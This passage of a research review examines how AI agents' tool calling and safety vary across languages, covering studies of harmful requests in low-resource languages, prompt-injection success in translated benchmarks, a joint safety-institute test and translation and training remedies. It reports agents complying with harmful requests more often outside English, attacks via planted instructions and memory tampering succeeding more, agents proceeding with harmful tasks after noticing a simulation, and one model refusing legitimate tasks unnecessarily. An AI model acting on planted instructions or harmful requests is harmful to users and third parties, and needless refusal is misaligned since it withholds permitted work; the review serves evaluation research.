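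The system prompt mattered much more. Across all models and languages, the rate of harmful action was 2.8% when the system prompt included an instruction to refuse and 13.6% when it didn't. Even with the instruction, however, Llama 3.1 8B took harmful action on 40% of Hindi requests, compared with 1% of English ones. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 took no harmful action in any of the five languages.

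The researchers also tested whether social pressure works better in some languages than in others. None of the 40 interactions between pressure and language was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five had uncorrected p-values below 0.05, when about two would be expected by chance. The smallest was 0.016, or 0.33 after correction, and it suggested that one kind of pressure works less well in Spanish than in English.

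Even the remaining differences may be partly due to translation, which no bilingual reviewer checked systematically. The requests were written in Portuguese, so a poor Portuguese translation can't explain the Portuguese result. But Claude translated them into English, and if it made them a little blunter than the originals, models would be more likely to refuse the English versions.

### Harmful requests in low-resource languages

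*Lumen-bench* covers only widely used languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) covers Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole as well as Chinese and Hindi. The researchers gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help carry it out. An agent can refuse before fetching the page or after reading it. Fetching a page does little harm in itself, so the researchers measured the two decisions separately.

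| Models | Language | Fetched the page | Harmful answer after fetching | Fetched and answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models (3–14B) | English | 62% | 64% | 32% |
| | Chinese, Hindi | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| | Four low-resource | 92% | 53% | 47% |
| Two larger open models (27–31B) | English | 33% | 56% | 19% |
| | Chinese, Hindi | 41% | 64% | 26% |
| | Four low-resource | 40% | 63% | 25% |
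| Four closed models | English | 39% | 47% | 18% |
| | Chinese, Hindi | 44% | 67% | 29% |
| | Four low-resource | 71% | 61% | 43% |

(The last column is not the product of the other two, because it leaves out runs whose final answer the judge could not score.)

Averaged over the ten models, agents fetched the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the other six languages. The closed models were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo than in English. They fetched the page for 39% of harmful requests in English and 73% in Igbo. To check whether models simply use tools more when a request is hard to read, Nawal and colleagues also asked for harmless summaries of the same pages, and the closed models fetched about 95% of these in both languages.

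Bad translation does not explain the result either. Among requests that three checking models all accepted as faithful translations, the increase was still 23 points in Igbo and 19 in Swahili. On the same requests, the share of harmful answers from the closed models rose by 31 points in Igbo and 21 in Swahili. All four increases remain statistically significant after Holm's correction, but the larger open models' increases of 5 and 8 points do not.

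The language of the answer had a separate effect. When the request was in English and the page was in Chinese or Hindi, the closed models gave harmful answers 12.3 percentage points more often if told to reply in the page's language than if told to reply in English. For Igbo and Swahili, the difference was 1.4 points and may be zero. Of all the answers that became harmful in the page's language, 52% had been refusals in English. Translating the page without specifying a reply language had no consistent effect, and the models mostly kept answering in English.

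Of the 296 requests in this study, 80 concern copyright, and models seldom refuse those in any language. Without those 80, agents in every group of models still fetched more pages when requests were not in English. The closed models all came out in 2025, and it is unknown whether current models behave the same way in Igbo.

### Safety through incompetence

In low-resource languages, 53% of the small open models' answers were harmful once they had fetched a page, compared with 64% in English. The models look safer by this measure, but they also fetched nearly every page, so the lower rate may not be a sign of caution.

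More likely, the small models did not understand the requests. When Nawal and colleagues asked them to summarise each request in English, the models identified the goal of 99% of the English requests but only 10 to 48% of those in each low-resource language. The researchers then separated the requests, excluding those about copyright, by whether the model had understood them. When it had, harmful answers were about as common in the low-resource languages (71%) as in English (68%), but when it had not, they fell from 64% to 54%. Poor comprehension may therefore make an agent less safe, because it doesn't recognise a reason to refuse, but then make it appear safer, because it can't do what the user wants.

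A score that records only harm cannot separate these possibilities:

P(harm) = P(agent tries) × P(agent succeeds, if it tries)

Suppose an agent attempts 30% of harmful requests in English and succeeds in 80% of those attempts. In Igbo it attempts 60% and succeeds in 30% of those attempts. Its harm rate, the share of harmful requests it completes, is 24% in English and 18% in Igbo, so it scores as safer in Igbo even though it attempts twice as many harmful requests there. If the next version succeeds as often in Igbo as in English, the harm rate in Igbo will rise to 48% even if the agent still attempts 60% of the requests.

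Nawal and colleagues also had a model sort the harmless answers by cause. When the small models had to write in Chinese or Hindi, 40% of these answers were real refusals, while 51.5% blamed the language or were unusable. In Igbo and Swahili, the shares were 18% and 79%. Some vague answers may have withheld help deliberately, and not counting these as failures lowers the 51.5% to 34.5% and the 79% to 62.5%. For the larger open models and the closed ones, between 70% and 91% of the harmless answers were refusals, depending on the language. No person checked the sorting, so the exact shares are doubtful, but a few wrong labels would not explain the wide gap between small and large models.

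A direct check is to give the agent a legitimate task that needs the same tool. Bonás and colleagues did this for 11 of their requests, pairing the bribe, for instance, with the payment of an authorised invoice. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 legitimate tasks across the languages and prompts and did nothing harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did nothing harmful, but completed only 61 of the tasks. It may have been able to do the rest but refused or asked for clarification unnecessarily. Even so, its lack of harmful actions is weaker evidence of good judgment than Gemini's.

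Across all 30 models, in 18% of the harmless outcomes the model also failed the matching legitimate task. Excluding every pair where the model failed the legitimate task raises the rate of harmful action only from 9.5% to 9.9%. Inability to do the task therefore explains little of the apparent safety in these five languages, but much of it for small models in Igbo or Lao.

This check scores legitimate tasks more strictly than harmful ones. A legitimate task counts as completed only if every required argument is right, while a harmful call can count even if some arguments are wrong. Llama 3.1 8B completed 22 of the 110 legitimate tasks and took harmful action in 22 of the 110 harmful ones, but only four of those harmful actions were in pairs where it had also completed the legitimate task. Many of its harmful calls might have failed in a real office.

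### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

The broadest multilingual evidence on prompt injection comes from *MAPS* (2025), in which Hofman, Brokman and colleagues translated 805 tasks from four English benchmarks into 11 languages. Three of the benchmarks measure performance on GAIA's research questions, mathematics problems and software repairs. The fourth measures security, and its 400 tasks include planted instructions, tampering with an agent's stored memory and misuse of tools.

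Security declined the most outside English. Attacks on an agent running GPT-5-mini succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% on average in the other languages. On GAIA, where the agent ran OpenAI's o1, accuracy fell from 47.4% in English to 35.8% in the other languages. Scores on mathematics and software fell by less than two points, probably because much of those tasks is equations and code, which stay the same in translation. An attack counts as successful only if the agent carries it out, so if agents also became worse at completing tasks outside English, the security figure understates how much more easily attackers could mislead them.

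The results for individual languages are less credible than the average. In Chinese, Portuguese, Japanese, Hindi and Korean, between 53% and 59% of attacks succeeded. In Arabic, Hebrew, German, Russian, Italian and Spanish, between 39% and 43% did. Nothing about the languages explains this division, which puts Portuguese at 57% and Spanish, a very similar language, at 39%. When Hofman and colleagues switched from GPT-5-mini to Qwen2 7B, Chinese went from the highest attack success rate to the lowest, below even English. Attacks succeeded more often than in English in all 11 languages with GPT-5-mini and in ten with Qwen2, so the overall increase outside English is fairly well supported, but these results can't reliably rank the languages.

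Translation may account for about half of the increase. In one variation, the researchers translated the requests back into English before the agent received them, and 40.4% of attacks still succeeded, 7.7 points above the original English rate. The agent was working in English, so reading another language can't explain this gap. Hofman and colleagues attribute it to deeper limits in how agents reason across languages. A simpler explanation is that two rounds of translation changed the wording of the tasks.

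The language of the attacks is also unclear. According to the description of the method, the attack text was left unchanged, but the discussion refers to translated attacks. If the text stayed in English, the test measures how an agent handles an English attack in a Hindi task, and attacks written in Hindi remain untested.

### The safety institutes' joint tests

In a joint exercise in July 2025, government AI safety institutes and related offices tested how agents handle harmful requests and planted instructions. Singapore led the work on this subject. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covers English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Each language had 156 tasks, about half on leaks of sensitive information and half on fraud. Some requests were malicious, some were innocent but led the agent to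 planted instructions, and some were innocent but easy to carry out unsafely, such as a request to email a person who shares a name with another contact.

The scoring rules prevent an agent from passing just because it can't operate the tools. The agent must refuse a malicious request outright, so it doesn't pass if it attempts the task and fails. On a risky but innocent request, it must either finish the task safely or ask for the missing information. The drawback is that an agent can have a low pass rate without being dangerous. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks.

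The institutes did not name the two models. Model A, which is larger and closed, passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. Model B, which is smaller and open, passed between 14% and 35%, with a mean of 23%. Across both models, the pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, but this advantage came from Model A alone. Neither model showed a consistent pattern across languages and types of risk.

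A pass rate near 46% on 156 tasks, each run once, has a margin of error of about eight points. Model A's pass rates differ across languages by more than that, but different people graded each language. Some graders were quicker than others to mark a run as impossible to assess, and Seah and colleagues kept those runs in the total, which lowered the pass rates for those graders' languages. The test therefore can't show which languages are safest.

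The teams translated the descriptions of about 1,000 tools, but changed the names of tools and variables only where programmers who speak the language would do so. When the names in a task no longer matched those in its tools, an agent could again fail, this time on a safety test. Seah and colleagues conclude that people have to review tasks and tools together. They also recommend making simulated tools more realistic, because agents sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation and went ahead with a harmful task while warning against doing the same in real life.

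Grading was the other difficulty. The two LLM judges disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of runs on average, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute. Seah and colleagues found the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, and the judges were usually too lenient. If an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, human graders failed it for starting, while some LLM judges passed it because the harm was incomplete. France's institute tried a different grading prompt, which has a separate question about whether any tool call failed, so that broken tools and refusals no longer get the same label.

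## Remedies without retraining: instructions, translation and interface design

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change the text it receives, or change its tool calls before they run. Luo and colleagues tried three simple methods on MLCL, where tools expect English but models often fill in parameter values in the user's language. They added a line to the prompt ("IMPORTANT: Pass all parameter values in English"), had the model translate the request into English before writing the call, or had it translate the values after writing the call.

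### Three remedies applied to one request

Suppose a Hindi speaker writes मैं कल मियामी पहुँचूँगी। मेरे लिए एक फ़्लैट ढूँढ दो। ("I'm arriving in Miami tomorrow. Find me an apartment.") The tool accepts only this call:

`find_home(city="Miami", type="apartment", arrival="tomorrow")`

The table gives invented examples of how each remedy could still fail.

| Remedy | Values in the call | Remaining error |
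|---|---|---|
| None | मियामी, फ़्लैट, कल | All three values are in Hindi |
| Instruction to use English | Miami, apartment, कल | The model ignored the instruction for one value |
| Translate the request first | Miami, flat, tomorrow | "Flat" has the right meaning but the wrong form |
| Translate the values afterwards | Miami, flat, yesterday | The form of "flat" and the day are both wrong |

The Hindi word कल means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow", and only the verb in the request shows which one the user means. A translator that receives only the parameter value has to guess. Luo and colleagues found that translating the whole request generally worked better than translating the values, which they attribute to this missing context. A wrong translation can also be worse than none, because a strict tool would reject कल and the agent could try again, but the tool might accept "yesterday" and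 search for the wrong day.

All three remedies reduced mismatches in Chinese and Hindi, but none brought performance up to the English level. Models followed the instruction inconsistently. It substantially reduced mismatches in the GPT-5 family, had mixed effects in Qwen 3 and had little effect in Granite 4. Translation removed more mismatches but introduced synonyms and standardised spellings that fail exact match, like "flat" in the example. Luo and colleagues again give no error rates in the text, so it isn't clear how much of the gap each remedy closed.

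None of these methods can recover details that the translated request has already lost, such as the bed being queen-size. Other failures would disappear with a tool that accepts synonyms, so translation would work better with such a tool than the remaining gap suggests, though "yesterday" would be wrong in any tool.

### Why the remedies do little for Igbo

In Igbo, the remedies helped little and sometimes increased errors. Mismatches were rare, and most failures came from misunderstood requests. Translation can also make the model fail on requests it would otherwise have handled correctly.

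Let p be the share of requests that already pass, m the share that fail only because of the language of a value, and d the chance that translation spoils a request that would otherwise pass. If translating the request fixes every mismatch but doesn't help with misunderstood requests, then

change in success = m(1 − d) − p × d

In the invented figures used earlier for tolerant tools, 60 of 100 requests pass in each language, and another 30 in Chinese and 5 in Igbo fail only because of the form of a value. If translation fixes those failures but spoils 10% of requests, success rises by 21 points in Chinese and falls by 1.5 in Igbo. Translation helps only if the share of requests it spoils (d) is below m / (m + p), where m is the share that fails only because of form and p is the share that already passes. That limit is 33% in Chinese and about 8% in Igbo. d is probably higher in Igbo, because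 a model that misreads Igbo will also translate it badly.

Luo and colleagues used the same model to translate and to call the tool, so that a better translator could not account for any improvement. This makes sense for a diagnosis, but developers would be more likely to use a separate translation service, and their Igbo result is little evidence of how well that would work.

### When translating into English helps

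Outside tool calling, a separate translator can help a great deal. *Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven prompting methods in 24 languages on six benchmarks, which included mathematics problems and factual questions. The table gives average scores for three of these methods, all of which ask the model to reason step by step.

| Model | Languages | Reasoning in the original language | Reasoning in English | Google Translate first |
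|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | High-resource | 53.8 | 59.6 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Low-resource | 41.8 | 49.6 | 59.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | High-resource | 41.5 | 51.3 | 56.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | Low-resource | 28.8 | 36.5 | 54.4 |

Google Translate helped most in low-resource languages. Llama 2 solved 8% of the mathematics problems in those languages when told to translate them itself, and 50% when Google Translate translated them first. A good translator might therefore also improve Igbo tool calls by preventing some of the misunderstandings that MLCL's remedies did not fix.

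Translation did worse where the wording or local knowledge mattered. In an exam question about a Swahili proverb, translation into English turned one of the possible answers into "smallpox". On Chinese exams in language and social science, translation lowered the scores of two models built for both Chinese and English. Another test used requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, with GPT-4o judging the answers. GPT-3.5 gave better answers to the originals in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, while Llama 2 did better with translations for all ten languages tested.

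These models are several generations old, and newer ones need less help with Spanish or Chinese. It is still plausible that translation helps when the translator handles the language much better than the model does and the task doesn't depend on the original words. Tool calls often depend on those words, for instance when they contain a name or a search term.

A developer could keep the user's original words by giving the model both the original and an English translation, but this may hurt its reasoning. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) finds that English context often helps Llama and Qwen models understand a question, while redundant text in two languages interferes with their reasoning. Its method chooses the original, English or both for each input, and raises accuracy by 25 to 37.7% in low-resource languages. The experiments did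 not involve tool calls.

### Leaving the choice to the model

Giving the agent a translation tool is another option, but models often don't use it. Toolformer, an early tool-calling model from 2023, could call a translation program when answering questions about English paragraphs. It did so for 64 to 95% of questions in Spanish, German, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, but for only 7.3% in Hindi. It correctly answered 1.4% of the Hindi questions, while the model it was built on correctly answered 24% of the same questions in English.

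Qwen3-4B, a much newer model, behaves similarly. *Translate-R1* (Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) let it call a 122-billion-parameter translator up to twice per question. On multiple-choice questions in 12 low-resource languages, including Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic, it made 1.4% of its allowed calls and scored 49%. After further training with free use of the tool, it made 66% of its allowed calls and scored 76%. Similar training without the tool raised the score to only 54%, so most of the gain came from translation.

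Until a model has had such training, a developer who wants translation should build it into the software instead of offering it to the model as a tool. The software can translate every Yoruba request and leave French requests untranslated. This rule is crude because some Yoruba requests need no translation, but it doesn't rely on the model to detect its own misunderstandings.

### Agents that pass messages in English

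Multi-agent frameworks often make agents communicate in English whatever the user's language. *Translating the Translator* (Agrawal, Feng and Leung, 2026) measured how much this hurts performance. In its experiment, one agent extracts the relevant facts from a passage, and another answers a question using only those facts. In the English version, the model translates the facts into English, answers in English and translates the answer back.

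The researchers tested one model, Aya-23-8B, on 300 questions per language. It has 8 billion parameters, and they compressed it to run on a laptop. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the accepted one, except in the last column, which shows a score that gives partial credit for shared words.

| Language | Facts in the user's language | Facts in English | Loss in points | Loss with partial credit |
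|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 55.3% | 42.3% | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| Arabic | 43.0% | 26.3% | 16.7 | 16.8 |
| Chinese | 51.0% | 23.3% | 27.7 | 18.1 |
| Hindi | 44.3% | 13.7% | 30.6 | 27.9 |

In MLCL, translation reduced errors in Chinese and Hindi, so the two studies seem to disagree. Their results differ mainly because they score copying in opposite ways. In the other study, the accepted answers are phrases from the passage, in the user's language, so an agent does well by copying them. In MLCL, copying the user's words is the most common mistake, and translation corrects it.

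Each MLCL remedy that uses translation translates only once, into English, and nobody scores the reply to the user. By contrast, Agrawal and colleagues translate into English and back, then compare the result with the original wording. In one case "Sierra Freeway" came back as "Sierra Highway", which counts as wrong although a reader would probably understand it. In another, the model translated the name of the American football player Kony Ealy as "Be Like Eli", and the answering agent named Eli Manning instead. Chinese scores drop less when partial credit is given, which suggests that many of the Chinese answers were close to correct.

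A compressed 8-billion-parameter model is also a weaker translator than GPT-5 or a dedicated service, so stronger translators should lose less. But the answering agent received the question in its original English. A real system would also have to translate the question, which could add errors.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute much of the loss to translating the facts into English. In failed runs, the English facts overlapped less with the accepted English answer than in successful runs (57 against 84 on a 100-point scale). But judging from their counts, about 60% of the failed questions also failed without English, so poorly extracted facts may explain many of the low scores. They also expect models that rely more on English to lose more than Aya, a model trained for multilingual use. The Llama 2 results suggest the opposite, because a model that reads Hindi badly has less to lose by switching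 to English.

An agent that translates requests into English usually has to translate its replies back, so this loss is relevant to single-agent systems too. The loss is probably small for a message like "your order has shipped" and larger for an answer that depends on names or exact terms. Splitting the work between agents also lowered scores when no translation was involved. A single agent that read the passage and answered directly scored 8 to 13 points higher than two agents working in the user's language.

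### Translating the tool descriptions

The developer could also translate part of the prompt into the user's language. Kulkarni and colleagues translated either the function descriptions alone or both the descriptions and the general instructions. The table gives the relative change in fully correct calls, compared with an all-English prompt, when the translation matched the request's language.

| Language | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version): descriptions | Descriptions and instructions | Llama 3.1 8B: descriptions | Descriptions and instructions |
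|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | +4% | −6% | −3% | +6% |
| German | +15% | +4% | −15% | −7% |
| Spanish | +2% | −7% | −43% | +5% |
| Chinese | +14% | −2% | −20% | −27% |
| Japanese | +29% | +14% | −20% | −73% |
| Hindi | +45% | +29% | −46% | −61% |

Claude did best in every language with translated descriptions and English instructions. Llama's percentages are based on very few calls, and its Japanese results imply that it got only about 15 calls right with the English prompt.

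Developers should be cautious about copying this remedy, even with a strong model. MASSIVE-Agents requires values in the user's own words, and Hindi descriptions may make a model more likely to keep those values in Hindi. That would cause mismatches with a tool that expects English. Hindi descriptions also lowered Claude's score on English requests by 6%, so the software should select descriptions for each user instead of switching everyone to Hindi.

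Some gains from translation had little to do with understanding the language. Amazon's Nova Micro and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved with almost any translated prompt, because the English one often led them to write a comment or question before the call, which made the call invalid. The English prompt with a worked example and the instructions placed after the long list of functions also solved this. It raised Claude's average from 27% to 39% and Nova Micro's from 6% to 25%. Developers should therefore fix the English prompt before paying for translations.

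### A separate rule for each parameter

A general instruction to use English is wrong for tools that expect values in the user's language, like those in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*. In *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs*, a model trained on English tool calls often gave English values where the tool expected Arabic, and an instruction to use English would reinforce that error.

The language rule can go in the description of each parameter instead. For a messaging tool, the description of `contact_id` could include "copy the identifier exactly", and the description of `message` could include "keep the user's language". *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs* suggests describing functions and arguments in more detail to reduce formatting errors, but a limited search found no test of language rules for individual parameters. Models follow even one general instruction inconsistently, so they may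 not follow many specific ones reliably.

### Converting values in the software

Software can convert some values without relying on the model at all. *SEATauBench* does this to run its translated tests. With an invented Hindi example, the process is as follows:

1. The software shows the agent a booking tool whose `cabin` parameter allows इकोनॉमी or बिज़नेस.
2. The agent calls the tool with `cabin="बिज़नेस"`.
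3. The software looks up बिज़नेस in a table, replaces it with `business` and runs the tool.
4. The tool returns `confirmed`, and the software shows the agent the Hindi equivalent.

This works well for fixed lists, which can be short. The three services in *SEATauBench* have only 86 such values per language in total. Several Hindi spellings can map to the same English value, but each spelling must map to only one. If a translator used इकोनॉमी for both `economy` and `basic_economy`, the software could not determine which fare the customer wanted. The researchers checked all 430 translated values in both directions and found no conflicts.

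The method can also handle known entities, such as a shop's products or the cities an airline serves, if the developer keeps a table of their names and common spellings. These tables are harder to maintain than fixed lists. The same project that found no conflicts in its fixed lists had thousands of product names that differed between orders and the catalogue. Storing one translation with each product's identifier, and using it everywhere, would prevent this. When a user writes a name that isn't in the table, the software should ask the user or return an error, because guessing could result in an order for the wrong product.

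Free text can't be converted this way, since nobody can list every complaint, message or search phrase in advance. A message usually needs no conversion, but a search phrase for an English catalogue needs translation or a search engine that works across languages. Simple rules can convert Devanagari digits, but not कल, which means "yesterday" or "tomorrow" depending on the rest of the sentence.

A developer can redesign the tools to take fewer free-text parameters. For example, a place-search tool could accept मियामी or Miami and return an identifier, which the weather, hotel and flight tools would require. The agent could still choose the wrong Miami, but the developer would have to solve the spelling problem in only one tool.

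A limited search found no experiment that compares the same agent with and without this kind of conversion. *SEATauBench* uses it whenever the tool schemas are translated, so the results don't show how many failures the conversion prevents. The conversion can also miss cases, as Yano and colleagues found when they applied the benchmark's method to Japanese.

For fixed lists, conversion may have little benefit over an ordinary English schema, because the model can already copy an allowed English value. Conversion matters there mainly if the developer wants to translate the schema, and translating it didn't improve scores in *SEATauBench*. Conversion is more useful for names of places and products, which users write in their own script and an English schema usually doesn't list.

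## Training models to use tools in more languages

A developer who can retrain a model can use thousands of correct tool calls as examples instead of describing the rules in a prompt. Each example consists of a list of tools, a request and the correct output. Supervised fine-tuning, the most common method, adjusts the model's parameters to make that output more likely. Few such examples exist in languages other than English, so researchers usually translate English ones.

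### Making the training data

In *Enhancing Function-Calling Capabilities in LLMs*, Chen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) had a commercial language model translate English examples into Traditional Chinese. They instructed it to leave function definitions unchanged and to translate argument values only where Chinese would be reasonable. *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs* uses similar rules. It keeps function names, parameter names and identifiers unchanged and translates other values.

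One of its Arabic examples offers the model eight tools with English names. The request is ما الفرق بين الإلهام والرؤيا الصالحة؟ ("What is the difference between inspiration and a true dream?"), and the correct output is:

`islamic_knowledge(question="ما الفرق بين الإلهام والرؤيا الصالحة؟")`

Examples like this teach a model to keep values in the user's language, which is right for this tool but wrong for one that expects English. *Benchmarking Hindi LLMs* (2025) does the opposite in its Hindi version of BFCL, translating the conversations but leaving the accepted answers in English. A model trained on Hindi data written under the Arabic rules would probably fail many items on that test, even if it understood Hindi well.

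Training data also needs requests that no available tool can handle, or the model may learn to call a tool every time. Chen and colleagues made these from ordinary examples by deleting the tool needed for the correct call and replacing the call with a marker meaning "answer directly". Without `islamic_knowledge`, for instance, the Arabic example would still offer tools for images, speech, translation and news, but none that could answer the question. Adding 1,000 such examples to a training set of about 220,000 made the model better at recognising English requests that needed no call. Its success rate on these rose from 37.5% to 57.5% with one prompt format and from 47.5% to 65.4% with another. Accuracy on ordinary calls fell by about one percentage point or less.

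### Translated examples in Chinese and Arabic

The Chinese experiment used Breeze-7B, which its developers had adapted to Traditional Chinese. After training on English tool calls and general instructions, the model made correct calls for 85% of English requests but only 52% of Chinese ones. Adding 19,000 examples translated from tasks already in the training set raised the Chinese score to 62%, without introducing any new tools or tasks. This is fairly good evidence that part of the model's deficit was specific to Chinese, although some of the gain may come from learning when the test requires a value in Chinese.

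For a more direct comparison, the researchers studying Arabic trained the same pretrained model, the 9-billion-parameter Fanar, on either the English or the Arabic version of two large datasets, Glaive and xLAM. The table shows how often each trained model chose the right function and got every argument value right.

| Test set | Arabic requests: trained on English | Trained on Arabic | English requests: trained on English | Trained on Arabic |
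|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaive | 69% | 78% | 90% | 88% |
| xLAM | 61% | 75% | 85% | 82% |
| Eight new tools | 45% | 77% | 56% | 56% |
| One new tool for questions about Islam | 14% | 36% | 33% | 33% |

Training on English instead of Arabic lowered the Arabic scores by 9 to 32 points, while training on Arabic instead of English lowered the English scores by at most three points. With the new tools, the model trained on Arabic chose the right function for English requests more often than the model trained on English (80% against 70% with the eight tools). The researchers suggest that the Arabic training data covers the subjects of these tools better, but that seems unlikely because the Arabic examples are translations of the English ones. A simpler explanation is that the Arabic examples still contain English tool descriptions, so the model is trained on both languages, whereas the English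 examples contain no Arabic.

Much of what the model learned from the Arabic examples was probably which language to use for argument values. The researchers examined 249 errors from all their experiments in which the model chose the right function but got an argument wrong. In 53% of the errors on Arabic requests, the value was in the wrong language. Only 7% of all 249 errors were values with the wrong meaning. The test expected Arabic values. If it had expected English ones, training on Arabic would probably have helped less, and might have hurt.

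### General instruction tuning

Developers usually also train a model on general tasks such as chat and summarisation so that it follows instructions. *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs* compares Fanar with and without this instruction tuning, using English tool data in both cases. With instruction tuning, the model called the right function for 86% of Arabic requests that needed one of the eight new tools, up from 66%, and for 69% of those that needed the question-answering tool, up from 25%.

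The instruction-tuned model also made more unnecessary calls. It made no call for 74% of the Arabic requests that needed none of the eight tools, down from 97%. Training on both Arabic and English tool data brought this back up to 89% and narrowed the gap between English and Arabic argument accuracy on xLAM from 24 points to 11.

In the Chinese study, adding general instruction data raised accuracy on calls in English from 75% to 85%, and success on English requests that needed no call from 38% to 50%. Chen and colleagues mixed the general examples with the tool examples, while Fanar's instruction tuning came before its tool training. Many general examples need no tool, so mixing them in may have helped the model keep answering directly when it didn't need one.

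For a developer with a small, fixed set of tools, training examples for those tools help most. In the Arabic study, adding about 20,000 examples for the eight new tools and 40,000 for the question-answering tool brought argument accuracy to 99% or 100% in both languages. The test requests came from the same sources as the new training examples, so requests from other sources might be harder.

### English only or all languages

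Zhang and Zhu (2026) built the dataset in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* from real online services instead of translating English examples. They collected 49,937 APIs and kept the 3,571 that worked reliably. GPT-4o wrote requests for them, usually in English for global services and in the local language for national ones. Two other models and 100 human annotators filtered the requests, leaving 17,540 tasks covering 40 countries and 29 languages. About 69% of the tasks are in English, and nearly two thirds of the rest are in Chinese. Only 29 tasks are in Swahili and two in Zulu.

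They then fine-tuned the same models on either the whole training set or only its English part, and tested them on non-English requests. The table shows F1 scores for the arguments.

| Model | Before training | Trained on English only | Trained on all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.2 | 79.6 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.5 | 69.8 | 75.2 |

Training on all languages raised the 7B model's F1 score by 34.56 points, or 64% of its starting score. Training on English alone raised it by 25.34 points, or 47%. Zhang and Zhu report the point gains as percentages, giving 34.6% for all languages and 9.3% as the difference from English alone, though the difference is closer to 9.2 points.

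F1 also isn't the share of calls that work. It combines precision (P), the share of the model's arguments that are correct, with recall (R), the share of the required arguments that it gets right:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A call with three of its four arguments right therefore earns partial credit, even though it might fail in practice.

English-only training produced 73% of the 7B model's total gain and 87% of the 3B model's. These shares do not reliably separate the part of the deficit due to general tool skill from the part due to language. The English part of the dataset is about 30% smaller than the whole, so some of the extra gain from the full dataset may come from having more examples. Leaving out Chinese requests also leaves out most of the Chinese services, so the models may have needed practice with those services as much as with the language.

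Part of the gain from English may come from learning this dataset's output format. It can't all come from that, though, because models trained on the full dataset also improved by 3 to 20 points in argument precision on three other benchmarks.

Training can raise a model's score on non-English requests without narrowing the cross-lingual gap. Training on all languages more than doubled the 3B model's non-English score, but its score on the whole test, which is probably mostly English, rose by more points. Its non-English score was 9 points below its whole-test score before training and 14 points below afterward. The 7B model had practically no gap to close, since it scored 54.2 on non-English requests and 53.8 on the whole test before training.

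### A Bulgarian model that never called a tool

In *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools*, Emanuilov (2025) created 10,035 training conversations in Bulgarian, though 87% of the function descriptions are in English. Emanuilov wrote the first examples by hand and had three commercial models generate more. In about 17% of the conversations, the assistant declines to use a tool because none is suitable. Emanuilov then trained three sizes of BgGPT, a Bulgarian model, on this data to produce the TUCAN models. The table shows their accuracy on 120 test cases.

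| Size | BgGPT | TUCAN | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6B | 50.0% | 78.8% | 28.8 |
| 9B | 78.3% | 86.7% | 8.3 |
| 27B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 0.8 |

The largest model's gain amounts to one test case. The smallest model started at exactly 50% because it never called a tool, and half the cases require a tool call. Most of its large gain therefore came from learning to call tools at all.

The 9B model had the opposite problem. When a user left out a required detail, it often called the tool instead of asking for the detail, and it handled 6 of 20 such cases correctly. After training, it handled all 20 correctly. Its total rose by only 10 cases, so it must have got four fewer of the other cases right.

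Neither of these problems is specific to Bulgarian, and 10,000 English examples might have fixed them just as well, but Emanuilov didn't train a version on English for comparison. The scoring also ignores the difference between Cyrillic and Latin spellings, so either София or Sofia would count as correct for the capital. It would miss many of the argument language mismatches that Luo and colleagues found in Chinese and Hindi. Scores on four general tests in Bulgarian changed by about two points at most, which suggests that tool training did little harm to the models' other abilities in the language.

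### Reinforcement learning on six websites

Monjur and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on 450 tasks, with 15 from each of their six websites in each of five languages. For each page, the model proposed eight actions. An action earned a reward of 1 if it had the same effect as the next step of a reference solution, such as opening the same page, and 0 otherwise. Training then made the rewarded actions more likely.

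On the remaining 1,800 tasks, both models improved by about 5% overall, and by more in Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic than in English. The paper doesn't specify whether these gains are relative or in percentage points, which matters because Llama 3.1 8B completed only 6% of the Amharic tasks before training.

Monjur and colleagues suggest that the training improved the models' understanding of the languages as well as their familiarity with the sites. However, the test tasks use the same six websites as the training tasks. A model could learn which Amharic label opens the shop's search page without getting better at Amharic elsewhere. It could already read the English labels, so it would have learned less from them, which could also explain the larger gains in the other languages. A website that neither model had seen in training would be a better test.

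### Languages absent from training

If training in one language helps in a language missing from the training data, the model must have learned something more general than the first language. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* tests this by training Qwen2.5-14B only on Spanish, with argument values that should be in the user's language. The table shows how often the model got the tool, the required arguments and their language right.

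| Training on Spanish | Italian | Dutch | French | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 55% | 42% | 46% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57% | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning | 56% | 57% | 60% | 58% |

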